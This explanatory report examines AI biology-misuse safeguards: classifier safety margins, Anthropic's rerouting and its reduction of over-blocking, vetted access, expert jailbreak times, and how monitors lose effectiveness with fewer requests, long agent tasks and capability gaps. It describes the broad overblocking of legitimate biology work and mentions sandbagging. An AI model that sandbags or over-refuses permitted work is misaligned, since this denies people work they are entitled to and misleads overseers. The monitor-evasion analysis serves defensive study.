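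Fable has two barriers against work on known weapons, because Anthropic kept its older weapons classifiers when it added the new ones. Research towards a novel weapon may get past the older classifiers, as the toxin work did, so the broad classifier matters most for that research.

None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights and runs a copy. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biology abilities this way if it made a determined attempt. It did not think such states were making that a priority. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

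### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so Anthropic still blocks a dangerous one that looks slightly safer than it is. In a post about its cyber classifiers, Anthropic said that it could adjust the size of the margin and had made Fable 5's larger than those of earlier models. At launch, Fable 5's margin in biology covered nearly the whole subject.

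A simple model shows what happens when the margin shrinks. Suppose that the classifier gives every request a score and blocks those above a boundary *t*. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of dangerous requests follow a curve of the same width centred on *d*. Then

share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of dangerous requests missed = Φ(*t* − *d*),

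where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Raising *t* blocks fewer harmless requests and misses more dangerous ones. Retraining can increase *d*, the distance between the two curves, and then both errors can fall.

| Classifier (invented numbers) | *d* | *t* | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
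| Same classifier, narrower margin | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Retrained classifier, narrower margin | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Both changes cut wrongly blocked requests by 86%, but one makes the classifier miss seven times as many dangerous requests as before, while the other does not increase the number it misses. Someone who knows only the 86% figure can't tell which change was made.

### The August revision

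On 7 August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier so that it rerouted fewer biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this rerouting fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules it is trained to apply, to describe permitted uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

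Fable 5 could now answer far more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. It still passed dual-use requests to Opus 5, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

If the mix of requests in the tests stayed the same, the 85% figure means that at least 85 of every 100 biology requests blocked at launch were ones Anthropic was willing to allow two months later.

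However, Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related rerouting had fallen by 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that rerouting fell by 85% for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures could differ considerably. If such requests made up half of all rerouting and nothing else changed, an 85% cut among them would reduce the total by only 42.5%.

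Anthropic didn't publish how often the new classifier misses dangerous requests. It said it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It also said the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would correspond to the last row of the table above. That is quite possible, since two months of work on a deliberately crude first version ought to improve it. But "generally" could mean that it misses 1% of dangerous requests or 15%.

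For its 2025 test of rapid retraining, the company published both the fall in successful attacks and the rise in false alarms. Publishing the same two figures for the August 2026 change, measured on one fixed set of requests before and after it, would have settled the question without helping an attacker much.

Outside testing doesn't show how much dangerous biology help gets past the new classifier. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, outsiders attacked the cyber safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the announcement gives no such figure for biology. User complaints won't reveal the misses either, because although a wrongly blocked biologist would probably complain, someone who got dangerous help would keep quiet.

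### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has judged its later models to be below CB-2, though with some hesitation. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* summarises the CB-1 judgement for Mythos Preview as "likely crossed". Anthropic also treated Opus 5, which takes over Fable's blocked biology requests, as having reached CB-1. In September, Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

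| Model | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons | Dual-use biology for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probably reached | Not reached | No general release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but near the border | Rerouted to Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Allowed, outside the weapons classifiers |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty | Rerouted to Opus models |

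Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards. By November 2026 it had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were again one model with two levels of protection.

Rerouting works only while the second model is clearly weaker, and that gap may be closing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models had 24 hours to design new proteins. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% when tested without its safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1's life-science abilities for vetted users in September, but by November an Opus model was doing better on at least one life-science task.

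This is a single test with a mostly medical purpose, and ordinary users get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. But if the pattern holds for more dangerous work, Anthropic will have to block more requests on its Opus models or accept that rerouting protects less than it did in June. The blocking has been tolerable because users still get an answer from Opus. If Opus blocked more of these requests too, users would need a third, still weaker model to answer them.

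### Vetted access

Anthropic deals with this by finding out who the user is. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved life scientists use Mythos models for professional research and development, and loosens the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for them. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the launch of Fable 5.1, when Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

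In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. The programme it launched instead is more cautious. It replaces the public biology safeguards with a looser set and leaves the other safeguards in place. This is better than a full exemption, because an approved vaccine researcher still doesn't need help with a weapon.

Anthropic had already vetted organisations by hand under its 2025 safeguards. Its staff checked whether an organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy, and how well it protected information. Information protection matters because attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts.

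Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic stores traffic to its Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some cyber customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until the system that stores logs with the customer is ready. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a drug company may for now have to let Anthropic hold records of its unpublished research to use the strongest model.

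The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor account behavior. For vetted users of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lifts some of the monitor's limits on dual-use help but still monitors them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Vetted life scientists, at first in US organisations | Customers who apply and pass vetting |
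| What it unlocks | Mythos models for professional research, and looser rules on Opus and Sonnet | Some restricted dual-use help on Astra |
| What monitoring remains | Adjusted biology safeguards and, by default, 30 days of stored traffic | The two-stage monitor |
| What others get for dual-use biology | A weaker model's answer | Astra's answer, if the monitor allows it |

The last row shows the main difference. OpenAI judges each answer and lets an unvetted biologist use its best model for much of the subject, so its protection depends on the monitor detecting dangerous answers. Anthropic relies less on that judgement for its best model, but its approach hinders honest users much more.

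Google is missing from the table because The Irish Times does not report whom it approves or what they can then do.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects vetting to be easier in science than it might seem, because AI companies can build on the procedures drug companies already have for handling dangerous materials. Having those procedures is a good sign that an organisation is careful. But they were designed to control physical access to the materials, and an employee can question a model from home, so an AI company that relies on them would still have to monitor what approved users ask.

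### The scientists' complaints

The launch version drew a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that Fable blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and thought that even a history of interest in biology might lead to refusals.

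Anthropic largely accepted the criticism about everyday questions. It had expected the broad classifier to frustrate people, but said that waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. The August revision addressed much of this complaint. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

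The biologist also objected that Anthropic made strong claims about danger while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and that governments might copy its restrictions. The biologist argued in the essay that useful research would suffer if every new model had to carry Fable's launch safeguards. The August revision doesn't resolve this, because the safeguards still block professional research.

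Blocking biology deprives researchers of useful help. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half did so in laboratory tests by outside organisations, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Designing such proteins is an early step in developing many drugs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks, and called an access programme one of the company's highest priorities. When the programme opened, a researcher at a small laboratory abroad could not use it, even for harmless work.

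Whether the danger justifies this loss is still a matter of opinion. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole path to a biological weapon, because the test would mean building one. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said scientists had not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, but he thought both scientists and governments were unprepared for it. He warned that a single accident could destroy public trust in science for years. That risk gives biologists who want fewer restrictions a reason to accept some, but it doesn't determine how much Anthropic should block.

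## What repeated testing shows as models improve

Anthropic blocked most of biology on Claude Fable 5, so its classifier did not have to separate dangerous research from ordinary research. Other models still depend on a monitor to make that distinction, and a monitor that does this well for one model may not do so for the next. One way to test this is to have the same experts attack each new model and record how long they need. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had been doing this for about two years with most of the leading developers.

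### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for forbidden biology requests, because a suitable attack was already public. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

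The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In 2025 the Institute's biology tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses, according to its review of the year.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a tester on the same Institute team, reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biology requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

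The results published in 2026 concern cyberattacks. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how effective the final version was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute tested the next model in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable.

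| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| Unnamed, described in December 2025 | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

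As of late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's list of publications showed no newer times for biology, so the public record on biology is a few figures from 2025 or earlier, all for unnamed models.

### What the hours measure

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is encouraging, but the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness that the company had left open, while the seven hours were spent by an expert searching for a new one. Closing known weaknesses is worthwhile because real attackers will try them first. But a company can close each weakness only once, so it won't necessarily make the same gain again. Another fortyfold increase would have brought the time to about 280 hours within six months. Nothing published since suggests that this happened, and in cyber tests the testers still needed only hours.

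Luck matters too, because each figure comes from a single search. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break and that the chance of success is the same in every minute of searching. The chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then

1/(1 + *r*).

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes. Luck alone would produce a ratio at least that large only about 2.3% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation. But the Institute presented this pair as an example, and a large ratio is easier to find when the example is picked from a larger set of tests.

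The testers also improve between models. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he called hours of work a rough metric. If better testers still need about six hours, the safeguards have improved. When testing GPT-5.6, the testers again had inside knowledge of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers flagged.

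The hours also don't show how many flags the testers set off. An ordinary attacker might lose an account because of those flags long before the seventh hour. But the testers always succeeded eventually, so the figures measure how long the safeguards delayed them.

### Investment matters more than capability

More capable models were slightly better on average at resisting jailbreaks in a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, a security company. The institute compared each model's score on the GPQA science questions with how often attacks on the model failed. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), although some researchers had once hoped that more capable models would understand a suspicious request well enough to resist jailbreaks without extra safeguards. However, the competition covered many kinds of harmful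 request and did not focus on biology.

The Institute concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. The model that took five hours to break on biology requests and 10 minutes on other requests is good evidence for this, because its general capability was the same in both tests but its developer had concentrated on preventing biological misuse.

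This makes long-term reliability difficult to forecast. If reliability depends mostly on spending rather than capability, the trend in model performance is not enough to estimate it, and a company can reverse any improvement by cutting its safeguards budget or releasing a cheap model without its best monitors.

### Fewer requests give a monitor fewer chances

Anthropic and OpenAI have assumed that a novice building a weapon would have to question a model for weeks or months. That assumption may weaken as models do more of the work in each answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. They could also write a laboratory protocol in seconds, while an expert would need several hours. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude drafted a whole grant application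 in about an hour.

If a monitor has a probability *q* of detecting each dangerous request, and detections are independent, the probability that it detects at least one of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the monitor has a 2% chance of catching a person on each request, it has a 98% chance of catching someone who sends 200 requests. If a better model lets the same person finish with five requests, that chance falls to 10%.

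| Dangerous requests | 2% detected | 10% detected | 50% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 97% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The monitor would have to detect about 55% of dangerous requests, instead of 2%, to catch someone who makes five requests as often as someone who makes 200. A company could therefore greatly improve its classifier and still catch fewer attackers if they make fewer requests.

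Reusable jailbreaks change these results. If nine attackers in ten have a jailbreak that the monitor never detects, and it detects 20% of the tenth attacker's requests, the average is still 2% per request. But the monitor would catch only about 10% of attackers who send 200 requests and 6.7% of those who send five. The fall from 200 requests to five makes little difference here, but only because the monitor was already missing most attackers.

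OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that when the monitor misses a prompt, it tends to miss the model's output too. On a set of difficult biology cases, the monitor had a recall of 87.7% on prompts and 89.7% on outputs. If the misses were independent and a flag on either one counted, the combined recall would be 98.7%. OpenAI reports 94.8% overall, which means about four times as many missed cases as independent misses would produce.

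When a project takes fewer requests, each request may also be easier to detect, because a request for a complete plan reveals more about its purpose than a question about one step. An attacker could still disguise the plan as legitimate research, and this possibility makes grant applications difficult to judge.

Laboratory work may keep the number of requests high for some time. In the Institute's internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed, though the extra questions may not have been the cause, since people who were making progress may have had more to ask. But experiments go wrong in ways that nobody can anticipate in the first request, which gives people reason to return to the model. The number of requests will probably fall fastest for planning, design and writing, which people can finish without waiting for an experiment.

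### Long tasks made of harmless steps

An AI agent, a model that plans a task and carries it out using software tools, can turn one request into hundreds of actions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that companies should monitor agents differently from chatbots. Evidence of chatbot misuse may be in a single question and answer, but with an agent it may be scattered across tool calls, code, data access and many separate steps.

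Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an agent that finds a paper, summarises some data, writes a script, queries a database and suggests an experiment. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they could form a dangerous project. The article recommends monitoring the agent's whole plan as it changes. A monitor would compare the agent's actions with its original goal, record its requests for more access, and alert a person if the work moves towards something forbidden.

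Scientists who split a project across sessions create a similar problem, but an agent's work is easier to follow in one respect. The model has to write each tool call, so the provider sees the calls in order and under one account. A person using a chatbot may do many of the connecting steps where the provider cannot see them.

Checking the whole plan takes a lot of computing, however. If an agent takes 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each step once processes 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the full history after every step processes

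1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens,

or about 100 times as many. Rereading the history after every 20 steps takes only 1.1 million, but the agent could then complete up to 19 more steps before the next check. Storing the results of earlier readings can reduce the cost, as can keeping a short summary, though a summary may leave out the detail that matters.

Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks with 200 steps. A provider would have to tolerate those interruptions or require stronger evidence before stopping the agent.

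OpenAI argues that long tasks can also work against an attacker, because serious help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and needing a different jailbreak for each one means more and more work. Long tasks also hinder an attacker whose jailbreak sometimes fails, but much less if it rarely fails. If one failure ends the task, a jailbreak that works on 95% of steps has only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. The chance is 37% for a jailbreak that works on 99% of steps, and 90% for one that works on 99.9%.

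The Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 were reliable enough to complete long cyber tasks. Biology is more worrying, because an agent may be able to do many steps of a dangerous project without any jailbreak. If no step breaks the rules, a monitor that checks each step separately is no more likely to catch a long project than a short one.

OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Its *Path to Astra* says that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle such context better than before, but OpenAI does not give a figure for the improvement. It has published recall for single prompts and outputs, so a comparable figure for whole projects would be useful.

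### When the monitor is weaker than the model

A monitor can also fail because it does not understand what it is reading. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to misuse if an attacker can communicate with it in a form that a weaker monitor can't follow. Even without any disguise, a strong model might propose a design whose danger only a specialist would notice, and a small monitor might miss it.

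How much this matters depends on what the monitor has to decide. A small classifier can recognise that a text is about viruses even if it can't follow the argument. Deciding whether a new design would make a virus more dangerous takes much more knowledge. Wider blocking, as on Fable 5, reduces the need for that knowledge but also stops more legitimate research.

The best test would vary the capability of both the monitor and the monitored model. For example, researchers could test all nine combinations of three monitors and three monitored models of increasing capability, with the same attackers, number of hours and false positive rate. If reliability depends on the capability gap between the two, recall should fall when only the monitored model improves and recover when the monitor improves as well. No published study seems to have done this for weapons monitoring.

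Some experiments partly test whether monitoring stays reliable as models improve. In Google's tests on cyber misuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 45% fewer weighted errors as a monitor than the cheaper Flash Lite, which shows that a more capable monitor can help. When He and colleagues compared model sizes, they varied the monitored model but not the attacks.

The Institute has tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. On small models, activation probes worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors that read the model's text became less accurate as the tasks became harder. Both methods lost accuracy on a larger model that used tools for a more complex task. Other kinds of monitoring may also lose accuracy as models improve, but the Institute changed the model and the task together, so it's unclear which caused the decline. The monitors also had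 trouble distinguishing deliberate failure from honest mistakes, and monitoring for weapons requests has no closely equivalent problem.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Companies can narrow the gap by building monitors from stronger models. In a cascade like Anthropic's, where the first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second, even a second stage as expensive as the main model would add only about 5.5% to the cost of the service. If the first stage is a probe, it uses the stronger model's internal states instead of relying on a separate, weaker model to interpret the text.

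OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor for both GPT-5.6 and Astra performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. The models became more capable over those releases, so steady performance could be an achievement. It could also mean that the test set lacks the harder material that only the newer models can write.

### Attackers and defenders can both automate

Expert hours will become a less useful measure if software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs less skill and can run it overnight.

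Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, then tested the best one on cyber tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI made further repairs.

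That zero applies only to the attack OpenAI had just fixed. The Institute's experts kept finding other universal jailbreaks, often within hours, although they had help that an outside attacker would not have. A huge automated search was therefore useful, but it did not replace skilled people.

It is unclear whether automation helps attackers or developers more. Developers can test a model privately before its release and see how every safeguard responds. An attacker usually has to test against the live service, where blocked attempts leave a record. But an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so developers have to find and fix as many as possible.

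Repair speed matters because new jailbreaks will keep appearing. If they become public at random at an average rate of *λ* a month, and each remains usable for *m* months, the share of time during which at least one is available is

1 − e^(−*λm*).

If new jailbreaks appeared at a rate of one a month and each took two weeks to repair, at least one would be available about 39% of the time. To reach the 10–20% of days that Anthropic predicted in 2025, the company would have to repair each one within about three to seven days. If automation doubled the rate of discovery, Anthropic would have to halve those repair times to stay in that range.

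Anthropic said it took "several weeks" to revise Fable 5's biology classifier. It made the revision to reduce wrongly blocked requests, so the timing does not show how fast the company can fix a jailbreak. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had admitted that it was fixing reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped. OpenAI says that before launching GPT-5.6, it fixed everything four private testing organisations had found, after more than a month of testing. It also worked to fix the jailbreaks the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

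Models have become harder to jailbreak, which leaves less for monitors to catch. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the improvement also holds over longer tasks, and the company reruns old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they concern cyber, but they show that a company can make a more capable model harder to jailbreak if it trains the model to resist.

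### Would it be easier to steal the model?

Some critics think companies and their testers are focusing on the smaller problem. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that misuse through an API matters less than theft of a model's weights. A stolen copy runs without the monitors, and a state that steals the weights might sell them, publish them or store them so insecurely that others steal them too.

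Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to worry less about misuse through the API. Monitoring only has to block help that attackers could not already get from open-weight, badly guarded or stolen models, and companies largely know how to do this. He also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. Protecting model weights from a determined state is much harder, and in August 2025 he thought companies were not on track to do it in time.

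According to the UK AI Security Institute's idea of an "adaptation buffer", monitoring is worth having even if theft or an open-weight release eventually defeats it. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so companies and governments can't keep every such model guarded forever. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the moment when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, giving governments and laboratories time to prepare.

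The delay before open models match closed ones may be short. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report, using outside data, put it at four to eight months. In 2026, the Institute found that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It has not published a similar figure for biology.

The risk of theft also removes only part of the value of monitoring. If a model's weights have a 20% chance of leaking widely while it is ahead of its open-weight rivals, monitoring still works in the other 80% of cases. If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, everyone else still has to use the monitored service.

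The weakest part of Stein-Perlman's argument is the claim that everyone would notice serious misuse in time. The first visible sign of misuse could be a biological attack. The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 became public because the company was examining how people used its models, so less monitoring would mean less warning. Restricting misuse can also keep significant capabilities from an attacker. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, though that is the company's own assessment.

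Stein-Perlman's argument is strongest for state weapons programmes, which may have both the hackers to steal a model and the scientists to use it. It is weaker for novices and small groups, who can open an account in a few minutes but probably can't steal a model's weights.
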